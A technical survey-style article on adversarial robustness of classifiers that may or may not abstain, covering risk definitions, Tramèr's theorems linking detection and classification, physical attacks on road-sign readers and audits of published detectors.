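# Adversarial robustness of classifiers that must always output a label

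## What does robustness mean for a classifier that must always answer?

A classifier is a program that takes an input and outputs one label from a fixed list. It might label a photograph with the name of a road sign, or an email as "spam" or "not spam". Developers usually build a classifier with machine learning. They fit it to many inputs whose labels they already know, then measure how often it labels new inputs correctly. An adversarial example is an input that the classifier labels wrongly after an attacker has altered it, often too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep labeling inputs correctly despite such alterations.

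An abstaining classifier may refuse to label an input that looks suspicious. It then outputs a refusal, written ⊥, and a person or a slower system can take over. Papers also call it a detector, or a classifier with a reject option. A non-abstaining classifier outputs one of its labels on every input. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that reads traffic signs in real time and has to output a label even when something about the image seems wrong. The car is moving, so whatever it does next amounts to acting on some label. If the program displays nothing, the car drives on as though the road had no sign.

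### Attacks on sign readers

Attacks on road-sign classifiers work outside the laboratory, though unevenly. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes black and white stickers on a real stop sign that made the classifier output the attackers' chosen wrong label in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) describes remotely triggered patterns displayed in near-infrared light, which people cannot see, and reports high success rates against 12 models from up to 20 metres away.

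Commercial cars have been harder to fool. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four commercial car models against published sticker attacks meant to hide a sign. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack method and vehicle, although some worked every time against particular functions of particular cars. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

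Part of the explanation seems to be that once these cars detect a sign, they keep it in memory until they have passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker who wants a false sign to appear needs to succeed only once. Suppose an attack fools the model in 80% of frames, the frames are independent, and a detection in any one of ten frames is enough to store a sign in memory. Hiding the sign then works with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 11%, while a false sign with the same success rate per frame almost always appears. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some hiding attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even for attackers with complete knowledge of the model. The definitions of risk that follow cover one input at a time, so the risk measured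 on single images may differ greatly from the risk over a whole drive past a sign.

### Metrics and budgets

Limiting what the attacker may change requires a metric, a rule that assigns a distance to every pair of inputs. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, or three per pixel for a colour image. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any one of these numbers. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ0 distance is how many of the numbers differ (called Hamming distance for strings of bits).

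The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance by which the attacker may change an input. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice in tests on small colour photographs, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A sticker changes far fewer pixels, but by much more, so an ℓ0 budget describes it better. A robustness figure means little without both the metric and the budget, because a classifier that withstands faint noise over the whole image may still fail against a sticker.

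### Risk with and without an attacker

Let *x* be a random input, *y* its true label, *f* the classifier and *d* the metric. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) defines three quantities, given below in slightly simpler notation.

Risk: R(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

Robust risk: RR(f, ε) = Pr[ some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y ]

Robust risk with abstention: RA(f, ε) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y, or some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε has f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} ]

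Risk is the ordinary error rate, without an attacker. For a classifier that must always answer, robust risk is the share of inputs for which at least one permitted change results in a wrong label. Leaving the input alone is a permitted change, so robust risk is never smaller than risk. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 values for each, so there can be as many as 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions of the image. The classifier must label all of them correctly, or the image counts as an error. Test results are often given as robust accuracy, which is one minus robust risk.

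Robust risk with abstention counts either the right label or ⊥ as correct on an altered input, but it counts ⊥ on a clean input as an error, since then f(x) ≠ y. Without that rule, a useless classifier that output ⊥ on everything would have a robust risk with abstention of zero. Garg and colleagues also justify the rule by noting that without it, a classifier's risk could be lower with an attacker present than without one. For example, if a classifier refuses 8% of clean inputs and no attacker can ever make it output a wrong label, its ordinary risk is 8%. Its risk with an attacker present would be 0% if refusals of clean inputs went uncounted.

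An example with 100 inputs and a fixed attack budget shows the effect of removing the option to refuse. When the classifier can refuse, it labels 62 inputs correctly under any attack within the budget. The attacker can make it refuse another 23 but cannot make it mislabel them, and can make it mislabel 10 more. It mislabels the remaining 5 even without an attack.

| Worst outcome within the budget | Inputs | Error if the classifier may refuse? | Error if it must answer? |
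|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 62 | No | No |
| Refusal | 23 | No | Depends on the label that replaces ⊥ |
| Wrong label, after a change | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong label, with no change | 5 | Yes | Yes |

Robust risk with abstention is 10 + 5 = 15%. Suppose the designer must replace every ⊥ with a label and leaves the other outputs unchanged. The 15 errors remain, so robust risk is still 15% if every replacement label is right. If each of the 23 inputs has at least one altered version with a wrong replacement label, robust risk is 38%, because the attacker will pick that version.

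Simple fallback rules tend to give a robust risk near the upper end. If the designer replaces every ⊥ with "stop", and 4 of the 23 inputs are stop signs, the other 19 become errors and robust risk is 34%. It may be impossible for any rule to reach the lower end, because an altered image that lies within the budget of both a "30" sign and an "80" sign can carry only one label, so one of the two originals must count as an error. The lower end of 15% also depends on the last 5 inputs having wrong labels. If they had been refusals of clean inputs, good replacement labels might have corrected them too, and the lower end would have been 10%. All these figures count errors equally and leave out any harm from the 23 refusals, which may be serious in a moving car.

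### When does an attack count as a success?

The formulas for robust risk compare the output on the altered input with *y*, the true label of the original. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call this the corrupted-instance definition, since the classifier must recover the original's label from a corrupted copy. They favour the error-region definition, which compares the output with the true label of the altered input. Under that definition, an attack succeeds exactly when it finds an input that the classifier mislabels.

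Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, use a stricter definition, under which the output must be wrong and the change must not have altered the true label. Diochnos and colleagues call a requirement of this kind strong adversarial risk. Suggala and colleagues also exclude any input that the classifier mislabels before the attack, because they consider this an ordinary error. They would therefore exclude the last 5 inputs in the example above.

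If no change within the budget can alter the true label, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree on every input, and the strong definition can differ from them only in how it treats errors on clean inputs. Garg and colleagues take this condition to hold for natural data such as images and voice. It holds only if the budget is small enough, and researchers have used budgets large enough to violate it.

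Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. By changing 20 pixels they turned a "3" into an image that people read as a "5". What counts as a successful attack on this image depends on the definition:

| Output on the altered image | Corrupted-instance | Error-region | Strong |
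|---|---|---|---|
| "3" | Attack fails | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
| "5" | Attack succeeds | Attack fails | Attack fails |

The corrupted-instance definition therefore counts a classifier as wrong when it labels the new image correctly and as right when it keeps the old label. Models trained for robustness did output "3". Tramèr and colleagues then examined a model with certificates, which are proofs that no change to a given input within a stated budget alters the model's label. The model had a certified accuracy of 87% on the test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Within this budget, an automated procedure changed the digit people saw in 37% of attempts, and alteration by hand did so in 88%. The model agreed with people on 60% of the automatically altered images and on 12% of those altered by hand, which is no better than chance. The proofs were correct,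 but they guaranteed a constant label even where the alteration had changed the right one.

Photographs present the same difficulty. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) change a picture of rose hips in four ways, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and a shift in colour saturation leave the fruit recognisable, but the fourth change turns the picture into one of a different class. No single ℓ∞ budget can allow the three harmless changes and exclude the fourth. Muthukumar and colleagues stress that robust accuracy measures whether a label is stable, not whether it is correct, and they suggest that a perfect score on such metrics may be neither achievable nor desirable.

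A metric that always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a metric could label every new input correctly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled example.

The definitions can also give very different results in a case simple enough to work out exactly. Diochnos and colleagues consider inputs that are random strings of bits, where each bit records whether a feature is present, and rules that output "yes" only when every feature on a list is present. Suppose the true rule lists 4 features and the learned rule lists 100. A random input lacks about 50 of the 100, so an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's output. By that measure, the rule looks very robust. But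 the attacker needs at most 5 flips to reach an input that the learned rule gets wrong. Switching on the 4 features of the true rule makes the right answer "yes", while the learned rule still outputs "no" because the input lacks dozens of the features on its list.

The error-region definition is better in principle, because it is the only one under which a perfect classifier always has zero risk and every real mistake counts. In practice, though, it requires someone to supply the true label of each altered input. The corrupted-instance definition needs only the label already in the test set, which is a good reason for its popularity. The choice between them makes no difference for a classifier that reads signs if the budget is too small to turn one sign into another.

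### What the attacker knows

Robust risk depends only on whether a harmful change exists, but an attacker's ability to find one depends on their knowledge and computing power. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. Testers use this assumption to assess a system's worst-case performance, and it covers adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may have query access, meaning they can submit inputs and see the resulting labels, sometimes with confidence scores. Gray-box attacks lie in between; the attacker might know the architecture but not the numerical parameters. In Garg and colleagues' formal game between attacker and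 classifier, the attacker has query access and a supply of fresh examples by default.

Carmakers do not publish their sign readers, so Wang and colleagues made their stickers against publicly available models and hoped the effect would carry over. This is called a transfer attack. A defence that holds against transfer attacks may still fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker can test attempts on the defended network itself. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers put two printed bars on a real 35 mph speed-limit sign and photographed it at four distances. Four ordinary networks read it correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the same four types of network with a new defence did so in 12. The bars came from an attack on other, fixed models, and the researchers left adaptive attacks to future work, so the result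 is only weak evidence that the defence would withstand them.

NIST observes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no proof of security against attackers with unlimited computing power, and that the evidence for most defences comes from tests. Certificates partly provide such a proof, but Garg and colleagues point out that changes larger than the certified budget can still fool a classifier without making the image look different to a person.

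A classifier has information-theoretic robustness if its robust risk is low even against attackers with unlimited computing power, so for most inputs no successful attack exists. It has computational robustness if its robust risk is low against attackers limited to polynomial time (running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length), even if successful attacks exist.

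## How much does the option to abstain help against small perturbations?

Suppose all inputs of class A lie at 0 on a line and all inputs of class B lie at 10. A classifier that cannot abstain does best to switch labels at 5. An attacker who can move an input by less than 5 cannot get it to the switching point, so robust risk is zero. An attacker who can move an input by 5 can bring either class to exactly 5, where any label the classifier outputs is wrong for one of them.

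An abstaining classifier can answer at 0 and 10 and refuse everything in between. The attacker can now force a refusal with the slightest change, but cannot force a wrong label with any budget below 10. On this line, the option to abstain doubles the budget a classifier can withstand.

The same reasoning applies to images, with the distance between the closest pair from different classes in place of 10. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this distance in ℓ∞ for the training images of four standard datasets, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They proved that a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class makes no errors at budgets below half this distance. A classifier that answered only on unaltered images would output no wrong label at budgets below the full distance.

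| Collection | Limit if it must answer | Limit if it may refuse | Usual test budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.369 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.106 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.047 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.090 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The last two rows leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. The usual perturbation budgets are below both limits, so a robust classifier exists for these images with or without the option to abstain. That doesn't mean we can find one, because both ideal classifiers depend on knowing where all the genuine images of each class lie.

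Tramèr proves that the factor of two also holds outside such ideal cases. He gives one rule that turns any abstaining classifier into a non-abstaining one, and another that does the reverse.

### Turning refusals into labels

Let *g* be an abstaining classifier with ordinary risk R(g) = α and robust risk with abstention RA(g, ε) = β, for any metric *d*. Tramèr's first theorem states that there is a non-abstaining classifier *h* with R(h) ≤ α and RR(h, ε/2) ≤ β. The proof constructs *h* by what may be called the copying rule. Given an input x′, which an attacker may have altered:

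1. Run *g* on x′. If *g* outputs a label, output the same label.
2. If *g* refuses, search for an input *z* with d(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 that *g* accepts, and output g(z).
3. If there is no such *z*, output a random label.

To prove the bound on robust risk, take a clean input *x* with true label *y*, and suppose an attacker with budget ε/2 defeats *h* on it. Then some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε/2 has h(x′) ≠ y. The wrong label came from one of the three steps:

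- If it came from step 1, *g* itself mislabels x′, which is within ε of *x*.
- If it came from step 2, *g* mislabels *z*. By the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so *z* is also within ε of *x*.
- If it came from step 3, *g* refuses everything within ε/2 of x′. That includes *x*, so *g* refuses a clean input.

All three outcomes count as errors in RA(g, ε), so every input that adds to the robust risk of *h* at ε/2 also adds to the robust risk with abstention of *g* at ε. Hence RR(h, ε/2) ≤ β. The bound on ordinary risk holds because *h* repeats every label that *g* outputs, so *h* can be wrong on a clean input only where *g* is wrong or abstains.

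The third case works only because a refusal of a clean input counts as an error.

In the earlier example with 100 inputs, the robust risk with fallback labels could be as high as 38% at the full budget. The copying rule guarantees a robust risk of at most 15% at half the budget, because it correctly labels all 23 inputs on which the attacker could force a refusal but not a wrong label.

### Turning labels into refusals

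For the reverse direction, let *h* be a non-abstaining classifier with RR(h, ε/2) = β. Tramèr's second theorem states that some abstaining classifier *g* has R(g) ≤ β and RA(g, ε) ≤ β. The construction, which we can call the boundary rule, refuses any input close to the boundary between two labels. On an input x′, *g* computes h(x′) and searches for an input within ε/2 of x′ that *h* labels differently. If there is one, *g* refuses, and otherwise it outputs h(x′).

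Suppose *h* gives the correct label *y* to every input within ε/2 of a clean input *x*. The search then finds nothing, so g(x) = y. If an attacker moves *x* to some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and *g* answers with a label ŷ, then by the boundary rule *h* gives ŷ to every input within ε/2 of x′. A point halfway between *x* and x′ is at most ε/2 from each, so *h* gives it both *y* and ŷ, and hence ŷ = y. Therefore, on every input where *h* is robust at ε/2, the attacker can make *g* abstain but can never make it give a wrong label.

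On the line, suppose *h* switches labels at 5, and let ε = 9.8. The boundary rule then abstains on every point from 0.1 to 9.9, which gives almost exactly the abstaining classifier from the beginning of this section. Applying the copying rule to that classifier produces one that again switches labels near 5.

Wherever halfway points exist, the two theorems combine into an equation about the best achievable classifiers:

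min over g of RA(g, ε) = min over h of RR(h, ε/2)

How much the option to abstain helps depends on the data. If an attacker needs nearly the same budget to defeat the best non-abstaining classifier on every input, doubling that budget may take the classifier from completely safe to completely defeated. If most inputs are either very easy or very hard to attack, doubling the budget changes little.

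### The parallel with error-correcting codes

The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send messages over noisy channels. A code represents each message by a longer string, called a codeword, so that the receiver can cope with a few changed symbols. The simplest code repeats a bit several times. If the smallest Hamming distance between two codewords is *D*, then up to *D* − 1 flipped bits can never turn one codeword into another, so the receiver can always detect the error. To correct it, the receiver picks the codeword closest to the received string (minimum-distance decoding), which is guaranteed to work only if fewer than *D*/2 bits were flipped.

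| Codewords | D | Flips it can always detect | Flips it can always correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 000 and 111 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0000 and 1111 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 00000 and 11111 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

As Tramèr points out, a clean input corresponds to a codeword and an altered input to a received string with errors. Refusing corresponds to detecting errors, and answering to correcting them. The copying rule is a version of minimum-distance decoding, although it doesn't have to find the closest accepted input, since the proof works for any accepted input within ε/2. The analogy doesn't extend to design, because an engineer can choose codewords that are far apart, but nobody chooses the distance between photographs of a cat and a dog.

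### When there is no halfway point

The copying rule works for every metric because its proof uses only the triangle inequality. The boundary rule also requires the halfway point *m*. Tramèr states the second theorem for an arbitrary metric, but it can fail for metrics that have no such points.

The first row of the table is a counterexample to the theorem. Let the input be a single bit, with 0 in class A, 1 in class B and both equally likely. Let the budget be ε = 1, so the attacker may flip the bit. A budget of ε/2 allows no change, so the non-abstaining classifier that reads the bit has zero robust risk at ε/2. The theorem would then imply that some abstaining classifier has zero robust risk with abstention at ε = 1, but none does. If the classifier labels both bits correctly, the attacker can flip the bit and get a wrong label every time. If it abstains on one of the bits, it makes an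 error whenever that bit arrives unperturbed. The lowest achievable robust risk with abstention is one half.

With the codewords 00 and 11, a non-abstaining classifier is again robust only when the attacker cannot flip any bits, but an abstaining classifier that refuses 01 and 10 is safe against one flip. Robustness at half a flip is the same in both cases, so we cannot infer from it whether refusing helps against a whole flip.

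The problem disappears for strings of bits when the budget is an even number of flips, because undoing half of the flips gives a halfway point. The same is true of digital images, whose pixel values change in whole steps. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is 8 steps, which split into 4 and 4, so the problem doesn't affect the theorem there. A budget of 7 steps can't be split equally into whole steps.

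*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) describes a defence called Counter-Attack that avoids halfway points. It is the boundary rule with a search radius of ε instead of ε/2. If the attacker moves *x* by at most ε to an input with a different label, then *x* is within the search radius of that input, so the method abstains. However, it also abstains on every clean input within ε of the boundary, which in the one-bit example means every input.

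### Patches

A sticker on a sign usually covers one connected area. Researchers measure the size of such patch attacks by the number of adjoining pixels changed, which Tramèr notes is not a metric. It violates the triangle inequality. For example, changing a 5-by-5 square in the top left corner of a 32-by-32 pixel image has size 25, and so does changing one in the bottom right corner. The triangle inequality would limit the size of the combined change to 50, but the smallest square that covers both corners is the whole image, with 1,024 pixels.

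This breaks the copying rule. Suppose *g* is robust to any single patch, and the attacker puts a patch in one corner. The search for an accepted input may then change the opposite corner and end at an image that *g* mislabels. That image differs from the original in two places, and *g* is robust to a change in only one.

A more general statement of the theorems fixes this. In the notation of *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023), U(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker can reach from *x*, and U²(x) is the set reachable by two such changes in a row. If the attacker can also undo every permitted change, both of Tramèr's proofs work without a metric, with the image after the first change serving as the halfway point. An abstaining classifier that withstands two patches then yields a non-abstaining one that withstands one patch, and vice versa. For an attacker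 with a single patch, however, this is not the same as a factor of two in patch size. An ℓ0 budget uses a true metric, but it also lets the attacker scatter the changes over the whole image.

### What refusing costs

The copying rule never makes ordinary risk worse, whereas the boundary rule gives correct labels only to those clean inputs on which *h* was robust at ε/2. If *h* labels 95% of clean inputs correctly but is robust at ε/2 on only 60%, the new classifier labels 60% correctly and refuses at least 35% even with no attacker present, which would be too many refusals for a sign reader.

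Robust risk with abstention also doesn't count refusing an altered input as an error, however small the alteration. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) found in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that this can hide how easily a defence is made to refuse. They examined CCAT, which refuses inputs on which a specially trained network has low confidence. On MNIST, it refused only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with abstention of 75.5% against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.4. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, some change no larger than 0.02 was enough to make it refuse, which is all an attacker needs if the aim is to stop the system from answering.

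Chen and colleagues therefore count a refusal as an error after a small change to the input, and as safe after a large one. They analyse a classifier that refuses every input within an adjustable distance *w* of the boundary of *h*. If a correctly labelled clean input lies at distance *D* from that boundary, the new classifier labels it correctly after any change smaller than *D* − *w*, and never outputs a wrong label after a change smaller than *D* + *w*. The two limits always add up to 2*D*, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount.

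On the line, *D* is 5. Refusing everything from 3.5 to 6.5 (*w* = 1.5) gives correct labels for changes below 3.5 and no wrong labels for changes below 6.5. Setting *w* to zero gives the non-abstaining classifier, with both limits at 5, and raising it almost to 5 gives a classifier that refuses nearly everything between the two classes. Chen and colleagues prove for two classes that no rule can improve on this trade-off in the worst case. The same trade-off applies to error-correcting codes. With the codewords 0000 and 1111, a receiver can correct one flip and still detect two, but must give up correcting to detect three.

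Abstaining lets a classifier avoid wrong labels under a wider range of attacks, but it also means the classifier gives the right label under fewer of them. This tradeoff matters when a system has to act.

### Computation and training data

Both rules require a search through all inputs within ε/2 of the one received, which may be intractable for a neural network. Marro and Lombardi consider ReLU networks, which combine sums, multiplication by constants and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They prove that deciding whether such a network gives a different label to some input within a given distance is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

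NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and approximate searches may do well on ordinary ones. Marro and Lombardi compared a pool of seven fast attack methods with an exact solver on networks of about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The fast methods overestimated the distance to the nearest input with a different label by about 4% on average for MNIST and 2% for CIFAR-10. An approximate boundary rule is therefore feasible, but it loses the guarantee. If the search misses a nearby input with another label, the classifier answers when it should have abstained, and an adaptive attacker will look for such inputs.

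Certificates offer a safer approximation. The classifier outputs its label if it can prove that the label is constant within ε/2 of the input, and refuses otherwise. As Tramèr notes, the proof can fail even where the label is constant, so this classifier refuses more often than one that uses an exact search.

Neither rule needs extra training data, since both change only how a finished classifier responds to inputs. Tramèr thinks that robust classifiers are currently limited mainly by a shortage of data, and that nobody knows how to make them more robust by using more computation on each input. He therefore argues that a claim of 90% robust accuracy with refusals at 8/255 should be as surprising as a claim of 90% without refusals at 4/255. He used this comparison to audit published defences.

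The argument rests on current experience and has exceptions in theory. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct a task on which computation after the input arrives provably adds robustness. Under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who does this extra computation withstands attackers who can defeat all fixed models that are trained with the same resources and need little enough computation to run. They designed the task for the proof, and it is generative, meaning that an input can have many valid answers. The result leaves open whether the same happens in recognising signs or photographs.

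The factor of two also assumes that the classifier is fixed before the attack. Palumbo and colleagues study a learner that chooses its classifier after seeing the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs, which may have been altered. Suppose some non-abstaining classifier makes no errors at a budget of 2*r*. If the learner must always answer, the earlier guarantee covers attacks up to *r*. Palumbo and colleagues add a boundary rule with a radius of one third of the attacker's budget and prove a guarantee that covers attacks up to 3*r*. Both figures come from sufficient conditions, not limits on what is possible, so abstaining may not actually increase the tolerable budget by a factor of three. The new procedure can also end without finding a suitable classifier.

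### Which impossibility results carry over

The copying rule also transfers bad news. Suppose a theorem shows that every non-abstaining classifier with a risk of at most α, however slow, has a robust risk of at least β at budget ε. Then every abstaining classifier with a risk of at most α has a robust risk with abstention of at least β at budget 2ε. Otherwise the copying rule would convert it into a non-abstaining classifier that violated the theorem. (Tramèr's text gives the last budget as ε/2, but the proof supports 2ε.)

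Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that high clean accuracy limits robust accuracy in an artificial task. The label *y* is +1 or −1. One feature of the input equals *y* with probability *p*, and many weak features each equal ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, their average predicts the label more than 99% of the time. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, and the average then usually points to the wrong label. At this budget, any classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). For p = 95%, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%.

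The copying rule implies that the same limit applies to abstaining classifiers at a budget of 4η. In this task, abstaining helps even less than that rule allows, because the limit already holds at 2η. After the attacker's shift, an input of class +1 whose strong feature is also +1 looks exactly like a clean input of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong, and the same holds with the classes swapped. Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of all clean inputs, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must label at least four fifths of them correctly. Those labels are wrong for the altered inputs that look the same, and the classifier cannot refuse the altered inputs without also refusing the clean ones.

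Researchers disagree about whether real data resemble this task. Yang and colleagues argue that they do not, because the classes in standard image collections are several times farther apart than the usual perturbation budgets. They attribute the loss of accuracy seen in practice to current training methods. Their measurements support this for curated collections, but not necessarily for less controlled images, such as photographs taken from a moving car in the rain.

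According to Tramèr, lower bounds on how much training data robustness requires carry over in the same way, as do trade-offs between robustness to different types of change. The copying rule uses no additional data, so if an abstaining classifier could be learned from fewer examples than the bound requires, a non-abstaining one could be too.

Results about efficient learning do not carry over to abstaining classifiers. Some theorems show that, for certain tasks, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a robust non-abstaining classifier, even though one exists. An efficient algorithm might still find a robust abstaining classifier for the same task. The copying rule would turn it into a non-abstaining classifier, but that classifier may need an intractable search for every answer, and the theorems do not rule out finding classifiers that slow.

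## Do classifiers that can abstain do better in tests under attack?

In theory, the best abstaining classifier withstands about twice the perturbation budget of the best non-abstaining one. Researchers used to report much larger gains, but most had tested their classifiers only against attacks that ignored the option to abstain. Many of those classifiers failed once attackers took that option into account. Later, more careful tests found modest gains, whose size depends on how the testers score abstentions.

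### An audit of 14 detectors

The copying rule means that a claim to have a robust detector is also a claim to have an equally robust classifier at half the budget, which can be compared with well-tested classifiers. Tramèr made this comparison for 14 detectors published between 2017 and 2021, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes).

Some of the papers reported a robust risk with abstention, and others gave two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector refuses, and the false-negative rate is the share of adversarial examples that it accepts. For these papers, Tramèr used a simple bound:

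RA(g, ε) ≤ false-positive rate + false-negative rate + ordinary error rate

One CIFAR-10 classifier had an ordinary error rate of 5%, and its detector refused up to 20% of clean images and accepted up to 19% of adversarial examples at an ℓ2 budget of 4. These rates add up to 44%, so robust accuracy with abstention should be at least 56%. The sum can count an image twice, for example if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also refuses it, so the robust accuracy implied by the papers may be higher. The bound assumes that the attacks in each paper were close to the worst possible, which was doubtful for most of them.

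Another CIFAR-10 detector, from 2019, had a claimed robust accuracy with abstention of 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. If that were correct, the copying rule would give a classifier that always answers and has a robust accuracy of 75% at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The error rate at that budget would fall from 70% to 25%. There is no mention of this improvement in the paper on the detector.

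Seven of the audit's 16 comparisons (two detectors appear on two datasets each) give an idea of the range:

| Images and metric | Detector's budget | Claimed accuracy with abstention | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
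| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Only two of the 14 detectors, those in the fifth and last rows, had claims below the record for classifiers. Tramèr describes the other 12 as implying robustness far beyond the best then known. That description fits nine of them, which exceeded the record by at least 11 percentage points. The other three exceeded it by 2, 4 and 7 points, which might be seen as ordinary progress.

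The implied classifiers would need an enormous search for every answer, but Tramèr doubts that this explains the difference, because he thinks the main obstacle is a lack of data. Existing training methods already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but not on new ones. Many of the detectors were also simple, and it would be odd if applying a standard statistical test to values inside the network had solved a problem that had resisted years of work.

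At least one claim could not have been right. The reported results imply an accuracy of at least 74% on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, well above the average distance from an image to the nearest image of a different digit. At that budget, an attacker can often substitute a genuine image of another digit, and a detector that accepts clean images has no basis for rejecting it.

### Certified detectors

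Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison, because no stronger attack can overturn a correct proof. A certified CIFAR-10 detector from 2021, which could abstain, had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 37% at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. A certified classifier from 2020, which could not abstain, had 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. In both cases, abstention about doubled the budget at which a similar accuracy could be guaranteed, as the theorems predict.

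Tramèr adds that a mismatch would have been less informative here than in the audit. With unlimited time, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every permitted change, so extra computation can clearly improve certified results. The theorems did not guarantee the agreement, which is evidence about the methods of 2020 and 2021.

A certified figure may also understate what a classifier withstands, since a proof can fail even when no attack would succeed. The gap is small for a certified classifier from 2020 on the public leaderboard RobustBench. Its predictions are provably robust and correct on 32.24% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, and it labels 32.64% correctly under actual attacks. The certificates came with a large loss of accuracy on clean images, where it scores only 44.73%.

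### The best classifiers that must answer

The records that Tramèr used have since improved. RobustBench ranks classifiers mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In 2026, the top-ranked CIFAR-10 entry labels 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. Its developers used adversarial training, which fits a network to attacked versions of its training images, and added 300 million synthetic images. Under attack, an ordinary network scores zero, an adversarially trained network from 2018 scores 44.04%, and the best one from early 2021 scores 66.56%.

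The leaderboard may be out of date. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from it, all dating from 2018 to 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same model first. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy for a network that isn't on the list. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the highest AutoAttack scores are around 60%, and the 30 models in *VanillaBench* average 46.7%.

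These classifiers also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% accuracy on clean images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. On ImageNet the figures are 77.94% and 91%.

Even the newer record classifiers are less robust than several claims in the audit imply. The two CIFAR-10 detectors with budgets of 20/255 and 26/255 imply classifiers with about 80% robust accuracy at 10/255 and 13/255. The best current classifiers reach about 75% at 8/255, and a larger budget can only lower that. The ImageNet detector in the table implies 76% at 5/255, while the best current classifiers reach around 60% at 4/255.

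### Why fixed attacks overstate detection

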